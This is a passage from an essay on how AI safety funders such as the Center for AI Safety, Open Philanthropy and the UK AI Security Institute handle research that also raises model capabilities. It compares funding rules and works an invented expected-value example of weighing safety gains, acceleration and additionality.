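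Defenders of the line answer that safety and capability can often be separated by measuring both. One of them argued that believing otherwise encourages risk-taking and lets researchers defend their projects with private calculations that nobody can check. They are right about hiring, because if any work on a model's internals counts as safety, a company can recruit people who want to reduce risk and have them spend most of their time fixing training runs. Reputation can also blur the line. Capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers and tend to admire what they can use, so a field that depends on their praise will drift toward improving scores. One interpretability researcher hoped the field would instead reward accurate understanding, whether or not it made any model better.

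The lack of a line between safety and capabilities work does the most harm when researchers decide what to publish. A researcher who cannot tell risky results from harmless ones has only two simple policies, to publish everything or to publish nothing. Publishing everything releases the risky results along with the harmless ones, while publishing nothing would have kept the induction heads paper from the people who used it to study safety.

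The line is more useful for such single decisions than for labelling whole fields, and different decisions need different tests. Someone choosing a job can ask what the daily work will be. A company claiming credit for a safer model should have to show measurements. The researchers who found induction heads could have asked who else would want a test of in-context learning that takes little compute, and how soon those people would have developed one themselves, even though they couldn't have measured the effect on architectures that didn't exist yet.

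## How funders treat the overlap, and how they could decide

A funder has to judge, for dozens or hundreds of proposals, who else would use the results and how soon others would reach them. It has to do this before any of the work exists, often with the applicants as its best source of information. Funders' published criteria vary widely in how they treat the overlap between safety and capability.

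### What funders publish

The Center for AI Safety, which mostly does research itself, has the most explicit rule. According to its *CAIS AI Safety Research*, it does not pursue research that improves safety by improving a model's general capabilities, because it wants its work to improve safety relative to capabilities.

The rule excludes work in which the safety gain comes from the capability gain, such as making a model more truthful by giving it more knowledge. Read literally, it permits a project that improves safety by another route and raises capability as a side effect. It also permits measuring capability. The center's publications include Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index, which it labels capability benchmarks. Developers can train toward a hard test, though the test itself doesn't make any model more capable. Another of the center's benchmarks, MASK, is closer to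 the rule's intent because it measures honesty separately from accuracy. In its tests, larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

The Center for AI Safety also gives outside researchers free use of a cluster of 256 specialised chips, and its description of that programme does not include the same exclusion. The cluster is for people working on machine learning safety, and applicants with other topics have to explain how their work would affect safety. New outside applicants also need an AI safety grant from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, so who gets in depends largely on another funder's criteria. One project that the center highlights found that a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A". People who rely on language models should know this, but the obvious next step is to fix it, which would make the models more capable.

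Schmidt Sciences (2026) offered grants of up to $5 million for research that helps people understand, predict and control risks from the most advanced AI systems "while enabling their trustworthy deployment". Its summary of the call sets no limit on capability gains. Since deployment is part of the aim, gains in usefulness look more like a goal than a side effect.

Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research through Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025). The detailed criteria, in Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), cover 21 research areas. They include no general rule against work that also makes models more capable, but the criteria for several areas address the overlap in different ways.

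For research on misbehaving models, the funder wanted cases where a model competently pursues a forbidden goal. It excluded cases where the model merely hallucinates or makes a mistake, because the funder expects those failures to fade as developers make models more capable. Ren and colleagues drew the same advice from their correlations, and the funder applied it by judging each proposal. Applicants proposing research on models that do more of their reasoning in writing had to go further than companies already have an incentive to go.

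Elsewhere, Open Philanthropy welcomed capability gains. It invited researchers to use interpretability to bring out a model's highest capabilities during safety tests, and noted that a strong version of this could make models more capable after training. For example, researchers might find and remove parts of a model's weights that are only noise. The funder also sought alternatives to adversarial training, partly because that method makes language models less capable, so a low alignment tax counted in a proposal's favour.

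The UK government's AI Security Institute awards £50,000 to £200,000 per project through its Challenge Fund. According to the institute's *Grants*, applicants must propose research that would not happen without the money. This is a test of additionality, the part of a project's effect that would not have happened without the funder.

The AI Security Institute's larger programme, the Alignment Project, has no such test among its main criteria. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five: relevance, feasibility, innovation, whether people can act on the results, and whether the team can deliver. None concerns capability side effects. The nearest thing to an additionality test is a request in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that applicants justify why they need the institute's funding. *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round awarded over £27 million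 to more than 60 projects, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the backers. Each backer may also score applications by its own criteria.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) took proposals for its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme, now archived, in 2023 and early 2024. The programme was based on the premise that safety requires more than improving accuracy and efficiency. NSF also wanted rigorous evidence for any claim that a system meets a safety specification, through analysis backed by experiments, mathematical proof or both, so a better score on an ordinary benchmark would not be enough.

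Scientists who try to influence funders leave the matter similarly open. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, limits its scope to making AI more trustworthy "rather than merely more powerful". The word "merely" leaves room for research that does both. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) hope the next edition will inform research funding, and in it they welcome the overlap in at least one area. They say that making AI agents more reliable and secure enables innovation as much as it serves as a safeguard, because doubts about agents' reliability and security are holding back adoption.

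### Five rules a funder could adopt

**Funders could exclude work with capability side effects.** The best argument for this rule is that companies already spend far more on capability than philanthropies spend on safety. A safety funder that turns such work down therefore hardly slows the field, and it saves its small budget for problems the field neglects. The rule also prevents applicants from justifying a large capability gain by predicting an even larger safety gain.

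The main objection is that the funder loses good research, and how much depends on the rule's wording. A funder using the Center for AI Safety's version could still support Damani and colleagues' reward for calibration. A ban on any capability gain would exclude that work, because weighting votes by the model's confidence turned better calibration into slightly more accurate answers. A strict ban can also favour the worse of two techniques. It would exclude the reinforcement learning that produced Jia and colleagues' safest models, because most mathematics scores rose slightly. It would still allow training models to imitate the SafeChain data, which in the same study weakened reasoning and made one model less safe.

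**Funders could accept capability side effects but require applicants to measure them alongside safety.** Before-and-after scores show whether a technique made differential safety progress, and a researcher who expects to report a capability gain may look for a version without one. Open Philanthropy made a similar request when it asked for new tests of misbehaviour to also measure any loss of general capability, and the same tests would detect a gain.

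A funder decides before the measurements exist, but it can reduce this problem by paying in stages. The AI Security Institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after recipients report on their milestones. A funder with that arrangement could make the first set of scores an early milestone and stop funding the project if they are bad.

Staged payment doesn't help with theory, or with studies that don't change a model, like the one on induction heads. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against requiring every project to show a direct link to a specific failure. Accidents in complex systems also have indirect causes, such as a poor safety culture or pressure to ship a product, and a funder that insists on direct links will exclude research on them. Requiring scores from every applicant would also exclude this research, so the requirement makes most sense for projects that alter a model.

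Funders could support only the safety techniques that companies would not pay for themselves. Developers already have a commercial reason to pursue techniques that improve their products, so a grant for one of these may do little more than save a company some money. The same grant could determine whether a technique that no customer wants gets developed.

Some versions of this rule are easier to check than others. Nobody can observe whether a project would have happened without the Challenge Fund. But an applicant to Open Philanthropy could show that a new method for written reasoning goes further than a commercial model that already relies heavily on written reasoning, such as DeepSeek's r1.

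The main objection to an additionality test is that companies decline to pay for work nobody will ever use, as well as for neglected work. A safeguard that halves a model's speed will easily pass the test, then go unused. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, which suggests that developers' failure to use safety techniques is as much of a problem as a lack of techniques. Additionality can also be temporary. RLHF would have passed the test when Christiano began working on it, but not a few years later.

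A funder worried about a result spreading can support the work on the condition that the researchers limit how they share it. The researchers might publish a new safety test at once but hold back a cheaper training method for six months. This works best when the parts useful for safety can be published separately from the parts that improve capabilities, because safety researchers then get most of the benefit while capabilities researchers wait.

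A technique's safety benefits often can't be separated from its capability benefits. A safety technique protects only the systems of developers who know about it, and academics need to publish. A funder that shares an unpublished technique with one trusted developer also gives that developer an advantage over its rivals.

Existing grant conditions mostly serve purposes other than managing the overlap. The AI Security Institute told applicants that it would set any publication limits case by case, and that projects with venture capital might raise additional concerns about commercial or sensitive information. Recipients keep their intellectual property but give the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence that it can extend to others. The licence helps safety techniques spread, along with any capability gains they bring.

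**Favouring work that pays for itself** is nearly the opposite of an additionality rule. The best argument for it is that developers will use the result. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that cheaper safety features make future designers more likely to include them. A feature that earns money should spread even faster. The UK government describes the Alignment Project as combining funding with "market incentives", including private investment in commercial alignment products. Investors in these products have to believe that customers will pay for them.

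Safety work that customers will pay for may not need a grant. Customers pay for the benefits they notice, so a startup that set out to detect deception in models could end up mostly debugging training runs.

A funder can apply an additionality rule and still prefer work that pays for itself if many companies would use the work but none would fund it alone, as with shared tests and standards. Song and colleagues compare such work to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete on aircraft but cooperate on safety information. They note that some safety advances give a developer almost no competitive edge, so developers have a reason to share them, but each also has a reason to let someone else fund them.

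### Two projects

An invented example shows how a funder could weigh side effects and additionality together. Two applicants ask for the same amount of money. Project A would produce 10 units of safety and 5 units of unwanted acceleration, and there is a 90% chance that someone would do it without the grant. Project B would produce 4 units of safety and no acceleration, with a 20% chance that someone would do it anyway. One unit of acceleration cancels one unit of safety. If S is the safety gain, H the acceleration and r the chance that the project would happen anyway, then:

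expected net effect of the grant = (1 − r) × (S − H)

For A this is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and for B it is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. Although A is the better project by 5 units to 4, B is the better use of the money because the grant is much more likely to make a difference.

The high chance that someone else would do A reduces both the expected benefit of funding it, from 10 units to 1, and the expected harm, from 5 to 0.5. People are tempted to discount only one of them. An applicant might count the full safety benefit but discount the harm from acceleration because others would probably have caused it anyway, which gives 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. A critical reviewer could discount only the benefit and get 1 − 5 = −4. Habryka accused some defenders of RLHF of discounting only the harm.

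In this formula, replaceability can't make a harmful project worth funding. If A caused 15 units of acceleration, its net effect would be −5. The 90% chance that someone else would do it reduces the expected harm to 0.5, but the funder would still do better not to fund it.

The ranking depends on the inputs as follows:

| Change to the example | Project A | Project B | Better grant |
|---|---|---|---|
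| None | 0.5 | 3.2 | B |
| A causes no acceleration | 1.0 | 3.2 | B |
| A has a 50% chance of happening anyway | 2.5 | 3.2 | B |
| A has a 30% chance of happening anyway | 3.5 | 3.2 | A |
| B has a 90% chance of happening anyway | 0.5 | 0.4 | A |
| Both have a 50% chance | 2.5 | 2.0 | A |
| Both have a 50% chance, and acceleration counts 1.5 times as much | 1.25 | 2.0 | B |

With everything else unchanged, A ranks above B if the chance that A's work would happen anyway drops below 36%, or if the same chance for B rises above 87.5%. Reducing A's acceleration can't change the ranking by itself, because A would score only 1 even if it caused none. A reviewer with a day to spend on these two proposals should therefore focus on finding out who else would do the work, and less on precisely estimating A's acceleration.

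The formula assumes that anyone else who did project A would do all of it. In practice, a company might develop only the profitable part, much as the Rufus-Air researchers kept RLHF but not Anthropic's human preference data. Suppose there is a 90% chance that someone would produce A's capability gain anyway, but only a 40% chance that someone would produce its safety gain:

expected net effect = (1 − 0.4) × 10 − (1 − 0.9) × 5 = 5.5

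A is now clearly better than B. If the two chances are swapped, the result is 1 − 3 = −2, and the grant does harm. A funder should therefore estimate separately how likely others are to produce the safety gain and the capability gain.

A grant's value also depends on what the other funder would do with the money it saves. Suppose the other funder for both projects is a philanthropy whose next choice is worth 2 units. Then A is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3 and B is worth 3.2 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6, so the gap narrows. If the other funder for A is instead a company that would put the savings into capability work worth −1, A falls to 0.5 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.4.

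### What the sum leaves out

A "unit of safety" has no natural size. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest measuring reliability in "nines". If a system works properly with probability p, its number of nines is:

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% has two, and one that works 99.9% has three. Each added nine cuts failures to a tenth. A reviewer who counts percentage points would score an improvement from 90% to 99% (9 points) ten times as high as one from 99% to 99.9% (0.9 points), while a reviewer who counts nines would score them equally. Percentage points are misleading when a single failure would be a catastrophe, because the later nines then matter as much as the earlier ones.

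Neither scale suits research whose safety benefit may be years away, such as theory or basic interpretability. If a funder ranks every proposal by expected units, those projects will tend to lose to ones with a benchmark score. Setting aside part of the budget for them would help, but the funder would then need another way to judge them. Open Philanthropy set a high bar for new model architectures and for conceptual work, and admitted it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones.

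The sum also counts each safety gain as permanent. If developers respond to a safer technique by taking more risk, only part of the gain survives, while the acceleration remains. If half of each project's safety gain survives, B's expected effect falls to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and A's falls to zero because its 5 units of acceleration cancel the 5 remaining units of safety. If less than half survives, A makes things worse. Risk compensation is therefore a bigger concern for projects with large side effects, even when their safety gain is also large.

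Applicants will also respond to whatever rule the funder announces. Under an additionality rule, a company-backed team can say that its employer would never pay for the project, which is very hard to disprove. In the example, A's score is five times higher if the reviewer believes its chance of happening anyway is 50% instead of 90%. Under a measurement rule, the team can choose tests that don't show the capability gain. A strict ban creates the worst incentive, because an applicant who would lose the grant by reporting a side effect has a good reason not to look for one.

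Funders could check claims that a project wouldn't happen without their money by following up on the applications they reject. If most of the rejected projects went ahead within two years, similar projects probably didn't need the money. The best comparison would be between proposals that narrowly won funding and those that narrowly missed it, since weak proposals may fail for other reasons. Funders could also record which parts of each rejected project went ahead. They might find that companies had taken up the capability work in many proposals and dropped the rest.

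### Philanthropies, governments and companies

A philanthropy doesn't have to earn a return or promote economic growth, so it is well placed to pay for safety work that has no market. It can also adopt a fairly strict rule against overlapping projects, because researchers can seek funding for them elsewhere. Its weakness is that its choices depend on what a few people know. Open Philanthropy said that its research areas leaned toward those its evaluators knew. A strict ban loses little good research when the philanthropy is one of many, but could end whole lines of work if it dominates the field.

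A government ministry that wants businesses to adopt AI may see acceleration as a benefit. If it adds A's 5 units of acceleration to the safety gain instead of subtracting them, A scores 0.1 × 15 = 1.5, which is still less than B's 3.2. Funders who disagree about the pace of AI can therefore agree on some grants if they take additionality into account.

Governments also have to treat applicants equally and follow subsidy law. Britain's AI Security Institute may have to turn away an enterprise that has received more than £315,000 in certain public grants over three fiscal years. But governments, unlike philanthropies, can fund an unprofitable safeguard and then require developers to use it, which overcomes the main objection to funding what companies won't pay for. Bengio and colleagues think better methods aren't enough without stronger incentives and accountability, and governments can supply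 both.

A company knows better than any outsider which of its safety projects it would do for commercial reasons. It has little reason to reveal this, since it gets more credit if the public believes all its safety work is a sacrifice. It may also prefer to keep a technique with a large capability benefit to itself. This limits how much the technique speeds up capability progress elsewhere, but it leaves rival systems without the safety benefit.

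Company money is easier to justify in a joint fund, where it can pay for tests and standards that every member would use. It still adds nothing if a company cuts its own safety budget by the same amount. Before making an award, a fund with company backers could also ask them which shortlisted proposals they already plan to pursue. Some would refuse to answer or give misleading answers to protect their plans. But if a company named a proposal, the funder would have better evidence than anything in the application about whether the work would happen without a grant.
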